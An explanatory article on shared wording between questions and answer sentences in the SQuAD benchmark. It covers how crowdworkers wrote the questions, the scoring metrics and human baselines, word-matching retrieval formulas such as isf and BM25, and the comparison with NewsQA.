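# Shared wording between questions and answers in SQuAD: how it arose and what it does to model scores

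## The SQuAD reading test and how it is scored

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a collection of about 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Four computer scientists at Stanford University published it in 2016 to train and test programs that answer questions about a text. Each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the program has to pick out the answer from its words. Many of the questions repeat words from the sentence that answers them, which makes that sentence easy to find by matching words. Since shortly after the release, researchers have tried to work out how much of a program's score comes from this repetition and how much from reading.

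### Why researchers wanted a large test

Reading tests for computers existed before 2016, but the ones that people had written were small. A set from 1999 held 600 questions from school reading exercises for grades three to six. MCTest, from 2013, had 2,640 multiple-choice questions, four for each of 660 short stories. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, judged such sets good in quality but too small for the statistical models of the day, which needed a great many examples to learn from. Even the fairly simple baseline they built had 180 million features.

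Datasets of the necessary size existed, but programs had generated them, usually by removing a word or name from a sentence and asking for the missing text. These are called cloze items. News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail yielded about 1.4 million of them, and children's books another 688,000. No person had asked these questions, and it was doubtful how much reading they required. Danqi Chen and colleagues had just reported that the news set required less reasoning than its users had supposed, and that programs were already close to the best achievable score on it.

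The Stanford group wanted a reading dataset comparable to ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that had driven progress in image recognition. They wanted people to write the questions, and they collected about forty times as many as MCTest has.

### What an item looks like

Each question in SQuAD comes with a paragraph, called its passage. The first sentence of one passage defines precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity". The next lists drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail as the main forms. The passage later describes how droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud".

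The first question on this passage is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and recognize that "under" indicates a cause, not a place. Another question asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and the answer is "graupel". A third asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

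All three answers, like every answer in the dataset, are spans, or unbroken stretches of the passage. The correct span is called the answer span, and the sentence containing it is the answer sentence. The program gets no list of options to choose from. A passage of L words contains L(L+1)/2 possible spans, so a 120-word passage has 7,260, though most of them are nonsense. About a fifth of the answers are dates and other numbers, a third are proper names, another third are common noun phrases, and the rest include adjectives, verb phrases and whole clauses.

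The rule lets a computer mark the answers, but it excludes the interpretative questions of more advanced school tests, which readers must answer in their own words. The Stanford group acknowledged this limitation.

The full set has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, which the group drew at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia. They cut the articles into 23,215 paragraphs. Paid online workers read each paragraph and wrote up to five questions on it, and were told to use their own words. The group put four fifths of the articles into a training set, from which programs learn. They split the rest equally between a development set, which anyone may use for trial runs, and a test set, which Stanford keeps private. Competitors send in their programs, and Stanford runs them on the test set.

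### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The Stanford group had at least two more workers answer each development and test question, so a program can be right by matching any of the collected answers.

Exact match is the share of questions on which the program's answer is identical to one of these reference answers, with no credit for partial matches.

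F1 does, by counting the words that the two answers have in common. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the program's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall, R, is the share of the words in the reference answer that the program's answer includes. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "1996" and the program returns "in 1996". One of the program's two words is in the reference, so P = 1/2. The program found the reference's only word, so R = 1. F1 is then 2 × 1/2 × 1 divided by 3/2, or 0.67, while exact match is zero. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a similar dataset of questions about news articles, uses the same pair of answers but mistakenly gives the F1 as 0.5. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 against any of them counts, and the overall score is the average across all questions.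 SQuAD scores are usually reported as percentages, so 0.67 becomes 67.

F1 is meant to reduce the penalty for harmless differences of this sort, but it counts matching words regardless of meaning. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and the program returns "19 October 1521", two of the three words in each answer match, so F1 is 0.67, the same as for a correct year with an extra preposition.

### The human figure

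To measure how well people do, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer that workers had given to each test question against the other answers. These second answers scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most mismatches were about where an answer should begin or end ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than what the answer was.

Those numbers belong to version 1.0 of the dataset. Stanford University's public leaderboard uses version 1.1 and lists human scores of 82.3 for exact match and 91.2 for F1. Later headlines about machines beating people refer to these figures.

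The human scores on SQuAD are a rather easy standard for models to beat. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that scoring one arbitrary worker's answers against those of two others probably underestimates people, and that modest pay may have lowered the workers' performance further. The recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, gives an example in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building". The mismatch counted against the humans, although the fault lay with the question. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University told Full Fact that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

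Estimates of human performance vary with the procedure used. Trischler and colleagues had their own readers answer 1,000 development questions and got an F1 of 80.7. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took the majority answer of three workers on a sample of the same size and got 92.6. Because these estimates differ by about twelve points, 91.2 is better treated as a reference point for comparing scores than as a measurement of how well people read.

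### How the systems passed it

The original paper's baseline was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that scored candidate spans on features such as the words their sentence shared with the question. It reached an F1 of 51.0. Neural networks scored higher within months, and by mid-2017 the best system had reached an F1 of 84.7, according to Jia and Liang.

In the first week of January 2018, entries from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human exact match score with 82.65 and 82.44, margins of about a third of a point or less. Press reports overstated the results, as in Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). One of SQuAD's creators said at the time that even elementary school reading exercises were harder than SQuAD. Both entries were also still more than two points below the human F1 score. An entry from Microsoft Research Asia fell 0.02 points short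 of that score on 9 September 2018, and an improved version passed it on 26 September with 91.7, 25 months after the earliest date on the leaderboard. BERT, a Google model first trained on large quantities of unlabelled text, followed on 5 October with 93.2.

SQuAD is no longer useful for comparing the best models. The highest score on version 1.1, an F1 of 95.7 from LG AI Research, is also the latest entry, from July 2021, and the top five systems are within one point of each other. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated once its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined. They also point out that saturation can be good news if the models have mastered the task. Whether the top models had mastered the task in SQuAD depends a good deal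 on how its questions are worded.

### Overlap, artefacts and shortcuts

Lexical overlap is the degree to which a question and a text use the same words. It is very high between the graupel question and its answer sentence, which contains ten of the question's fourteen words if "form" and "forms" count as the same word. For "What causes precipitation to fall?" it is lower, at two words out of five. The amount depends on which text the question is compared with. Overlap helps a program find the answer when the question shares more words with the answer sentence than with the other sentences of the passage, but not when it shares equally many with all of them.

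Some overlap is unavoidable, since a question about sleet almost has to use the word "sleet". But the people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them, which made it easy to reuse its words. Someone typing a question into a search engine usually has not seen the sentence that will answer it. If SQuAD's questions share more words with their answers than search questions would, the excess is an artefact, meaning a pattern that comes from how the dataset was collected and that lets a system score points without having the ability being tested.

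A shortcut is a rule a model follows that works because of an artefact and fails without it. For example, a model could pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return a phrase of a suitable type that the question does not mention. A model can find "graupel" this way without knowing anything about weather.

Lexical overlap is a property of the data and can be measured before anybody has built a model, while a shortcut is a property of a model. High overlap makes the shortcut available, but it does not show that a given model uses it, because a model that reads properly will also get the easy questions right. Average F1 does not separate the two kinds of model either, since, as Jia and Liang observe, a model that relies on superficial cues will score well if the cues are right most of the time. To tell them apart, one has to test them on questions or passages where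 the cue is missing or misleading.

### Why rare words count for more

Simply counting shared words is a crude way to look for a sentence or a document. Almost any two English sentences have "the" or "of" in common, so a long and irrelevant sentence can beat a short one that contains the one word that matters. The standard remedy is to give each word a weight, its inverse document frequency (idf). In its basic form this is

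idf(w) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n the number of those that contain the word w. A word that occurs in every text has a weight of log 1, which is zero. The rarer the word, the higher the weight.

The texts can be whole articles, paragraphs or single sentences. The original paper prints four sentences of the precipitation passage. "Precipitation" occurs in three of them, so its weight, using natural logarithms, is log(4/3), or about 0.29. "Falls" occurs in one, so its weight is log 4, or about 1.39. When the question is what causes precipitation to fall, "precipitation" therefore does little to narrow the search, and "fall" counts for nearly five times as much, provided the program treats "fall" and "falls" as one word.

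BM25 is a widely used search formula that builds on this idea. Given a query, it scores each text in a collection by adding up a contribution for every query word the text contains, and then ranks the texts by their totals. The contribution of a word w is

idf(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and k and b are constants that the user sets. Repetition helps, but less and less. With k at 1.2 and a text of average length, one occurrence multiplies the idf by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4, and no number of occurrences by more than 2.2. The part with the lengths lowers the contribution in long texts, which contain more words of every sort and would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

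Plain BM25 ignores meaning, so it gives no credit for synonyms, but it can still find a sentence through other words the sentence shares with the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues illustrate the need to recognise synonyms with the question "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?", whose answer sentence has "referred to" in place of "called". A program has to connect the two expressions to understand the sentence, but it can probably find the sentence from the word "Rankine" alone.

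## How the questions were written in 2016

### The writing task

To prepare the passages, the Stanford group removed images, figures and tables from the 536 articles and dropped every paragraph shorter than 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. They then used a platform called Daemo to recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to be in the United States or Canada and to have completed at least 1,000 jobs, with an acceptance rate of 97%.

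Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers $9 an hour and asked them to spend four minutes on each passage, reading it, writing up to five questions about it and marking the answers. A worker who wrote all five in that time had 48 seconds for each, including reading, and earned 12 cents per question. One job covered a whole article. The article on oxygen had 43 passages, which at the recommended pace would take almost three hours and yield up to 215 questions.

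The passage stayed on the screen throughout because workers had to select their answers from it. They typed a question into a box, clicked "Select Answer" and highlighted the smallest stretch of the passage that answered it. Workers who could not think of five questions could stop at three or four, but the group marked this option as "worse". The finished dataset averages 4.6 questions per passage.

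The group tried to discourage workers from copying the passages' wording. It gave them a sample passage with good and bad questions and explained why each was good or bad. With every passage, it reminded workers to avoid the passage's words and phrases and encouraged them to ask hard questions. It also disabled copy and paste on the passage, so workers had to type out any phrase they reused. The paper doesn't describe any check on whether workers followed the reminder, or any penalty for ignoring it.

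Many workers reused the passage's wording anyway. One passage contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and a worker asked, "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The worker replaced "Students thronged" with "Who went" and kept the other six words in the same order. For most of the dataset, the overlap between question and answer sentence is above 50%, according to *Learning to Ask* (2017), a paper on generating questions by computer.

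*SelQA* (2016), which introduced another question dataset, describes encouraging workers to use their own words, but predicts that their questions will share vocabulary with the text anyway. SelQA therefore added a separate task, which SQuAD did not have, in which workers paraphrased the finished questions using different terms.

### Why the wording carried over

The shared wording probably had several causes. Only one of them, the influence of the visible text, has much experimental support, and that support comes from other writing tasks.

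Part of the overlap was unavoidable, because many names and technical terms have no everyday alternative ("chalcogen" and "silicon dioxide" in the oxygen passage, for example). Rajpurkar and colleagues did not estimate how large this part was. It cannot be all of the overlap, because the worker who asked about Wittenberg could have reworded "to hear Luther speak". However, people keep a lot of wording even when their only task is to reword. For *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021), researchers had workers rephrase questions built from templates. In a sample of 100, a little under half of the words in the rephrased versions were new.

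Time pressure may also have led workers to reuse the passage's wording, since turning a sentence into a question is quicker than thinking of fresh wording, and they had only 48 seconds per question. This remains conjecture because the Stanford group never varied the time allowed. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) collected a second set of questions on the same passages for *Know What You Don't Know*, they allowed seven minutes per passage and paid $10.50 an hour. Comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the new questions had to be unanswerable from the passage and workers saw the old questions as inspiration.

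The closest test of whether short writing time led workers to reuse the passage's words is indirect. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) compared the time workers spent writing multiple-choice questions with how much worse models did on those questions than people, and found practically no correlation (0.02). This result has little bearing on SQuAD's workers, who had 48 seconds per question. Judging by the pay, workers in the 2022 study took about eight minutes per question, and a difficult question may still reuse the passage's words.

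Question writers may also have reused the passage's wording because people are more likely to use a word they have just read, an effect psychologists call priming. *TyDi QA* (2020), which presents a multilingual question dataset, gives priming as the reason writers who have not seen the answer repeat less of its wording.

Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) tested a version of this idea in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*. They asked workers to describe restaurants and pubs, giving some workers written attributes such as "priceRange [cheap]" and others pictures that conveyed the attributes with icons on a map. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, descriptions written from text scored 0.82 for similarity to the attributes, and those written from pictures scored 0.62.

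This is decent evidence for priming, but the gap may exaggerate the effect. Scores on the scale depend on content as well as wording, and people working from pictures tended to leave out facts that are hard to draw, such as whether a place is a restaurant. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a later account of the method, reports these omissions and presents priming as an assumption about why the texts differ.

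Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, ran a more controlled experiment, changing one feature of the task at a time. In the standard version, workers saw a question about university courses and wrote two paraphrases of it. The researchers measured new wording with PINC, roughly the percentage of short word sequences in the paraphrase that don't appear in the original. The standard version scored 68. The score rose to 74 when workers saw another worker's paraphrase instead of the original sentence, which fits the idea that people take their wording from the text they are shown.

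The score was only 38 for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which the researchers attributed to the length of the sentences. Workers often kept large parts of them, sometimes in a different order. These newspaper prompts are probably the closest to SQuAD's, since they are long written sentences like those in an encyclopaedia.

The remaining possible cause of the shared wording is the rule that every answer be a span of the passage. A worker who makes up a question freely may find that no span answers it exactly. It is safer to replace a noun phrase in one of the passage's sentences with a question word, because the removed phrase is then certain to be a valid answer. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, think that SQuAD's incentives encouraged workers to do this, but they did not test it.

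People also copy from the passage when no rule requires it. In a trial reported in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021), workers wrote multiple-choice questions and could word the answer options as they liked. The instructions asked them to limit the overlap between the options and the passage, but options of one or two words still tended to come straight from the passage.

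### What instructions and examples can do

Every SQuAD worker saw the reminder to avoid the passage's words, so we can't tell how much worse the overlap would have been without it. The trial by Nangia and colleagues, which randomly assigned workers to four versions of the job, suggests that written instructions are a fairly weak safeguard. Workers who had only the instructions wrote answer options that averaged 3.7 words. In another version, experts graded the questions over several rounds, sent comments and kept only the better writers. The options in that version averaged 9.1 words, and the longer ones tended to rephrase the passage instead of quoting it. The questions were also harder for models relative to people.

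In a third version, workers had to explain what made their questions challenging, but this did not make the questions harder. About half of a sample of explanations were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial. Expert feedback did make the questions harder, but it raised the cost from $1.75 to $3.76 a question. SQuAD paid its writers 12 cents a question.

Jiang and colleagues offered workers a five-cent bonus for each paraphrase that no other worker had written, but the PINC score was 69, almost the same as before. However, the bonus rewarded workers for differing from each other rather than from the prompt.

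The examples in the instructions made more difference. When both examples changed only individual words, the score fell from 68 to 55, but 90% of the paraphrases had the right meaning, compared with 74%. This suggests that staying close to the original also appeals to writers because it leaves less room for error.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found signs in many datasets that workers imitated the examples in their instructions. For 14 of these datasets, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples, such as questions that start with "How long". On average, 72.7% of the examples followed that pattern, as did about 60% of the items that workers then wrote. Some of the patterns, such as "What" followed by an auxiliary verb, are so general that they would be common even without imitation.

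A test with ten participants is more convincing. When the instructions for writing questions about the duration of events included examples, 68% of the resulting questions used "how long", compared with 38% without examples. In another task, the most common pattern, "What is the name", fell from 32% to 8% without examples. The study shows that workers copy the examples in their instructions, but not whether SQuAD's own examples increased or reduced the overlap. SQuAD is not among the 14 datasets, and these patterns concern how a question opens, not whether it borrows words from the passage.

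### Low-effort writing

Some writers copy more than others. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 workers to write challenging multiple-choice questions about the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and collected 1,225 questions. They logged the time and keystrokes for each question, computed several signs of low effort and averaged them for each writer. One sign was copying, measured by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the passage and the question or its options. For the Wittenberg question and its answer sentence, that sequence is six words long.

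To check whether these signs of low effort reflected a habit of mind, the researchers gave the writers a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. The tempting answer for the lamp's price is $50, but the correct answer is $25. Among the 49 writers who took the test, the signs correlated moderately with the scores, and an index combining the signs had the strongest correlation.

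They then trained a model on questions from the third of writers who showed a given sign most strongly, and tested it on the other writers' questions. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Sign of low effort | Trained on writers who showed it most | Trained on random writers |
|---|---|---|
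| Little time spent | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Little text written | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Correct answer listed first | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Answer from the first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Writer's questions resemble each other | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Combined index | 83.4 | 86.9 |

Training on questions from the writers who copied most lowered the model's score by about three points. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the figures for random writers are averages of three runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in the copying row. Other results support the same conclusion. When the researchers labelled the questions by hand, those from the quarter of writers with the strongest signs of low effort more often required only simple word matching, while the rest more often required combining several sentences. Limited models, such as one that used only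 word overlap and one that was not given the passage, also did better on the low-effort writers' questions.

The researchers were less successful in finding out when people copy. If writers copied because they were tired, copying should have increased over time, but its correlation with the number of questions already written was −0.05. Its correlation with passage length was 0.13, and neither correlation was significant. But these workers had easier conditions than SQuAD's. They each wrote at most about 32 questions, one per passage, with almost four minutes for each. Fatigue could well have mattered more to someone writing 215 questions on oxygen for SQuAD.

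### The Stanford group's own check

Rajpurkar and colleagues examined how far the questions departed from the text by labelling 192 of them by hand, four from each of the 48 development articles. A question could have more than one label.

- 64.1% showed syntactic variation: even after the researchers had turned the question into a statement, its grammatical structure did not match that of the answer sentence.
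- 33.3% used synonyms for the main words of the answer sentence.
- 9.1% required general knowledge to connect the two, such as knowing that the European Parliament is a governing body.
- 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences.
- 6.1% were ambiguous, or had an answer that the researchers disagreed with.

They concluded that every question in the sample diverged in some way from its answer sentence, in vocabulary or in syntax.

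A question that diverges from its answer sentence can still be easy to match with it, like the one about the Rankine cycle. The two labels for vocabulary cover at most 42.4% of the sample, so more than half of the questions had neither. The paper's example of syntactic variation is "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The answer sentence starts with "Current faculty include" and later mentions "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington". The grammar is different, but a program could find this sentence by matching words, as it can for most SQuAD questions.

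A small minority of questions require more than one sentence to answer, and these are harder for a program that relies on shared words. One asks what collection the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold. The sentence that names the galleries says when they opened, but the answer is in a different sentence, which begins "They hold", so the program could easily pick the wrong one.

### Syntactic divergence

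The group also devised an automatic measure of the difference in grammar, which they called syntactic divergence. It relies on dependency trees, diagrams that connect each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the words that the question and the answer sentence have in common, ignoring differences of inflection. These are the anchors.
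2. In the question's tree, trace the path from an anchor to the question word ("who", "what"). In the sentence's tree, trace the path from the same anchor to the answer span.
3. Ignore the words along the two paths and keep only the grammatical relations. Count the insertions and deletions it takes to turn one path into the other. This number is the edit distance.
4. Do the same for every anchor and take the smallest distance.

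In the Wittenberg example, "Wittenberg" can serve as the anchor. In the question, it modifies "went", whose subject is "who". In the answer sentence, it modifies "thronged", whose subject is "students". Both paths go from a modifier to its verb to the verb's subject, so the distance is 0. The change from "thronged" to "went" doesn't affect the distance because the measure doesn't depend on vocabulary.

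A question can have high syntactic divergence from the answer sentence and still share many of its words. The Stanford group that built SQuAD gave an example with a distance of 6, in which the question is what impact the high school education movement had on the presence of skilled workers. According to the answer sentence, there was "an increase in skilled workers" during the movement. Six of the question's eight nouns and adjectives ("high", "school", "education", "movement", "skilled" and "workers") also occur in that sentence. The group also pointed out that a question with low divergence is not necessarily easy, because wrong answers elsewhere in the passage may have equally similar dependency paths.

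When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the development questions by syntactic divergence, the F1 of their logistic regression model fell as divergence rose, while human scores stayed about the same. They suggested that the size of such a drop could show whether a model generalizes in the right way. A drop was to be expected for this model because dependency paths were among its most useful features. Without them, its F1 fell from 51.0 to 46.4. The researchers did not sort the questions by shared vocabulary, so their results do not show how well the model or people would have answered questions that had few words in common with the answer sentence.

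## Measuring shared wording by finding the answer sentence (2016–2018)

Later in 2016, Trischler and colleagues at Maluuba, a company in Montreal, tested how often a program can find the answer sentence from shared words alone, which the Stanford group had not done. They ran a simple word-matching program on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a dataset they had designed to resist word matching. The program found the answer sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions and 35.4% of NewsQA's. The team was presenting NewsQA as the harder test, so it had an interest in a large gap. Other groups have since confirmed the SQuAD figure, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method.

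### How the NewsQA questions were written

NewsQA has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles chosen at random from about 90,000. As in SQuAD, paid online workers wrote the questions, and every answer is a span of the text. The main difference is that NewsQA's question writers never saw the article.

The workers who wrote questions saw only a CNN article's headline and the summary points that CNN publishes with it, and each wrote up to three questions. The instructions gave an example with three points about Sarah Palin, including one saying that Palin, from Alaska, had met John McCain. Trischler and colleagues allowed questions about the points themselves ("Where is Palin from?") and questions that only the article could answer ("What was the meeting about?"). They asked for questions with short answers, which ruled out "why" and most kinds of "how". They also rejected questions that shared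 many words with the summary points, so that workers would not treat the summary as a short article.

A second group of workers read the full article and highlighted the answer. They could also reject a question as nonsensical or report that the article did not contain the answer. On average, 2.73 workers answered each question. They did not agree on 43.2% of the questions, and for these a third group chose the best of the proposed answers or rejected them all.

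At least two workers supported the same answer span for 86.0% of the questions, and the experiments used only these. For another 9.5%, workers agreed that the article contained no answer, and for the remaining 4.5% they never agreed. SQuAD had fewer of these problems because its writers chose each question and its answer together.

### Inverse sentence frequency

Picking the sentence that contains the answer from all the sentences of a passage is called sentence retrieval. The Maluuba program did this with a score called inverse sentence frequency (isf), which applies the idf weights described earlier to single sentences. For each sentence, the program takes the words that also occur in the question and adds up their weights:

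isf score = sum of ln(N / n) over all shared words

Here N is the number of sentences and n is the number of sentences that contain the word. The program picks the sentence with the highest score. It ignores grammar, word order and synonyms, and it needs no training on questions and answers. The NewsQA paper does not specify the version of idf, or whether N counts the sentences in one article or in the whole dataset. The example below uses the basic formula and counts the sentences in a single passage.

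The passage is from SQuAD's article on Super Bowl 50. Jia and Liang print it with an extra sentence, left out here, that they added to mislead models. According to the first sentence, Peyton Manning was the first quarterback to lead two teams to multiple Super Bowls. According to the second, he is also the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, at 39. The third is about John Elway, who held the past record and "led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38", and it also gives his current job.

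The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Its words have the following weights:

| Words in the question | Sentences that contain them | Weight of each word |
|---|---|---|
| the, Super | 1, 2 and 3 | ln(3/3) = 0 |
| quarterback | 1 and 2 | ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| is, in, Bowl | 2 and 3 | ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| of, who, was, 38, XXXIII | 3 | ln(3/1) = 1.10 |
| what, name | none | not counted |

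The first sentence shares only "quarterback" with the question, for a total of 0.41. The second shares four words of that weight, for a total of 1.62. The third shares three of them and all five of the heavier words, for a total of 6.71. The program picks the third sentence, which contains the answer, "John Elway".

This calculation treats "Bowl" and "Bowls" as different words. If the program reduced both to the same stem, "Bowl" would occur in every sentence and have zero weight, but the third sentence would still score highest by a wide margin. It would also score highest without "of", "who" and "was", which have high weights only because the passage is so short.

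The word "quarterback" counts against the right sentence, since it occurs only in the other two. A reader has to connect "the past record" with the sentence before it to see that Elway was a quarterback. The program finds the right sentence without making this connection, because "38" and "XXXIII" occur only in that sentence.

### Does passage length explain the gap?

One objection to the comparison is that SQuAD's passages are short. They average 4.9 sentences, so a random guess finds the answer sentence about 20% of the time. NewsQA's articles average 30.7 sentences, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The isf program therefore does about four times as well as guessing on SQuAD and about eleven times as well on NewsQA. By that standard, NewsQA would have more useful overlap than SQuAD.

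To address this, Trischler and colleagues lengthened each SQuAD passage by joining it to its neighbours from the same Wikipedia article, then ran the program again. The chance level in the table is one divided by the average number of sentences.

| Text searched | Average number of sentences | Approximate chance level (%) | Answer sentence found by isf (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SQuAD passage | 4.9 | 20 | 79.6 |
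| 3 SQuAD passages | 14.3 | 7 | 74.9 |
| 5 SQuAD passages | 23.2 | 4 | 73.0 |
| 7 SQuAD passages | 31.8 | 3 | 72.3 |
| 9 SQuAD passages | 40.3 | 2 | 71.0 |
| 1 NewsQA article | 30.7 | 3 | 35.4 |

(The paper gives 79.4% for single passages in its text and 79.6% in its table, without explaining the difference.)

Seven joined passages are about as long as a NewsQA article, and the program still finds the answer sentence in 72.3% of cases. Length therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 44-point gap between the datasets. Accuracy probably falls so little because many questions contain a name or number that is rare even in a long text. A few more paragraphs about Super Bowl 50 would add many sentences with "Super Bowl" but few, if any, with both "38" and "XXXIII".

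The test controls for the number of sentences but not for how similar they are. Neighbouring paragraphs in an encyclopaedia tend to cover different aspects of a subject. A news report often mentions the same event and names several times, so more of its sentences are likely to match a given question. Some of the remaining 37 points could come from this repetition rather than from how people wrote the questions.

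### Results with other matching formulas

Two later papers repeated the comparison with different formulas. Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018) tried three in *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, including BM25 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF multiplies a word's idf by the number of times the word occurs in the text.

The third was Jaccard similarity, which gives no extra weight to rare words. It is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both combined. The Elway question has 13 different words and shares ten of them with the third sentence. Together they contain 35 different words, so their similarity is 10/35, or 0.29. For the second sentence it is 6/23, or 0.26. The right sentence again scores highest, but only narrowly, because the formula lowers the scores of long sentences.

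*Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) used a version of TF-IDF that also matches short sequences of words. The table shows how often each formula found the answer sentence, in percent.

| Formula | Source | SQuAD | NewsQA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isf | Trischler and colleagues | 79.4 | 35.4 | 44.0 |
| Jaccard | Wadhwa and colleagues | 79.28 | 38.11 | 41.2 |
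| BM25 | Wadhwa and colleagues | 74.26 | 43.45 | 30.8 |
| TF-IDF | Wadhwa and colleagues | 81.32 | 51.86 | 29.5 |
| TF-IDF with word sequences | Min and colleagues | 81.2 | 49.8 | 31.4 |

The SQuAD results are all between 74% and 82%, so the finding that word matching locates about four in five answer sentences is solid. The NewsQA results vary much more. Three of the four later results are well above the original 35.4%, and with those formulas the gap between SQuAD and NewsQA shrinks from 44 points to about 30. Differences in how the groups split the articles into sentences may explain part of this. NewsQA articles averaged 30.7 sentences for the Maluuba team but only 20 for Min and colleagues, and it is easier to pick the right sentence from 20. A gap of 30 points is still large, but 44 is probably too high.

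Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the formulas on ParallelQA, a set of 51 questions they had collected. Each question came with two passages on related subjects, one from a news article and one from Wikipedia, and the writers were supposed to ask questions that required both. The formulas found the answer sentence for 27% to 31% of the questions. These figures are rough, because each question accounts for about two percentage points. They suggest that people who can see the text can still write questions that are hard to answer by word matching, if the task is designed for it.

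The Stanford group's own results also support the SQuAD figure. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model chose an answer in the correct sentence 79.3% of the time. It was trained on tens of thousands of examples, but it found the correct sentence no more often than isf, which isn't trained on them. The model measured shared words by summing TF-IDF weights, which is nearly the same as isf.

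Min and colleagues trained a neural network specifically to choose the answer sentence, and it chose correctly for 91.2% of SQuAD's questions and 70.9% of NewsQA's. So for at least a tenth of SQuAD's questions, the answer sentence can be identified from the passage, but not by simple word matching.

### Other differences between the datasets

SQuAD and NewsQA differ in their source text as well as in what the question writers saw. SQuAD uses an encyclopaedia and NewsQA uses news, which may be harder to search. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, provide some evidence against this explanation. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on *New York Times* articles, with the same instructions, screen layout and time per task, and with passages of similar length. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard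 on the 10,065 new questions.

On the news text, the models' F1 was on average 3.8 points lower than on SQuAD, and human readers' F1 was 0.1 points lower. A neural network designed by Trischler and colleagues scored 70.9 on SQuAD's development questions and 49.6 on NewsQA's, so news writing alone seems to explain little of that 21.3-point gap. Other types of text can matter a great deal, though. With the same procedure, the models' scores fell by 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

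This evidence is indirect because Miller and colleagues measured F1, not sentence retrieval, and their passages were a few paragraphs long. Their study therefore does not show how much the repetition in a full news article interferes with word matching.

NewsQA's answers are also less reliable. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that someone who writes a question from a summary may ask something that doesn't quite fit the article, so it is unclear what to mark as the answer. The human scores are consistent with this, as the same four readers got an F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA. If people often disagree about the answer, they will sometimes disagree about which sentence contains it, and the program then loses points for a reasonable choice.

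The Maluuba team both hid the article and rejected questions that were too close to the summary, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

WikiQA, a 2015 dataset of real search questions, avoids several of these problems. Its questions come from Bing's search logs, and the task is to find the answer in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Bonadiman and Moschitti (2020), in *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection*, compared it with the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the later version that adds unanswerable ones. They counted the different words that each sentence shared with the question, without weighting them. The sentence with the most shared words was the right one for 65.5% of the SQuAD questions and 32.5% of the WikiQA questions. Random guesses would have been right for 18.3% and 14.4%.

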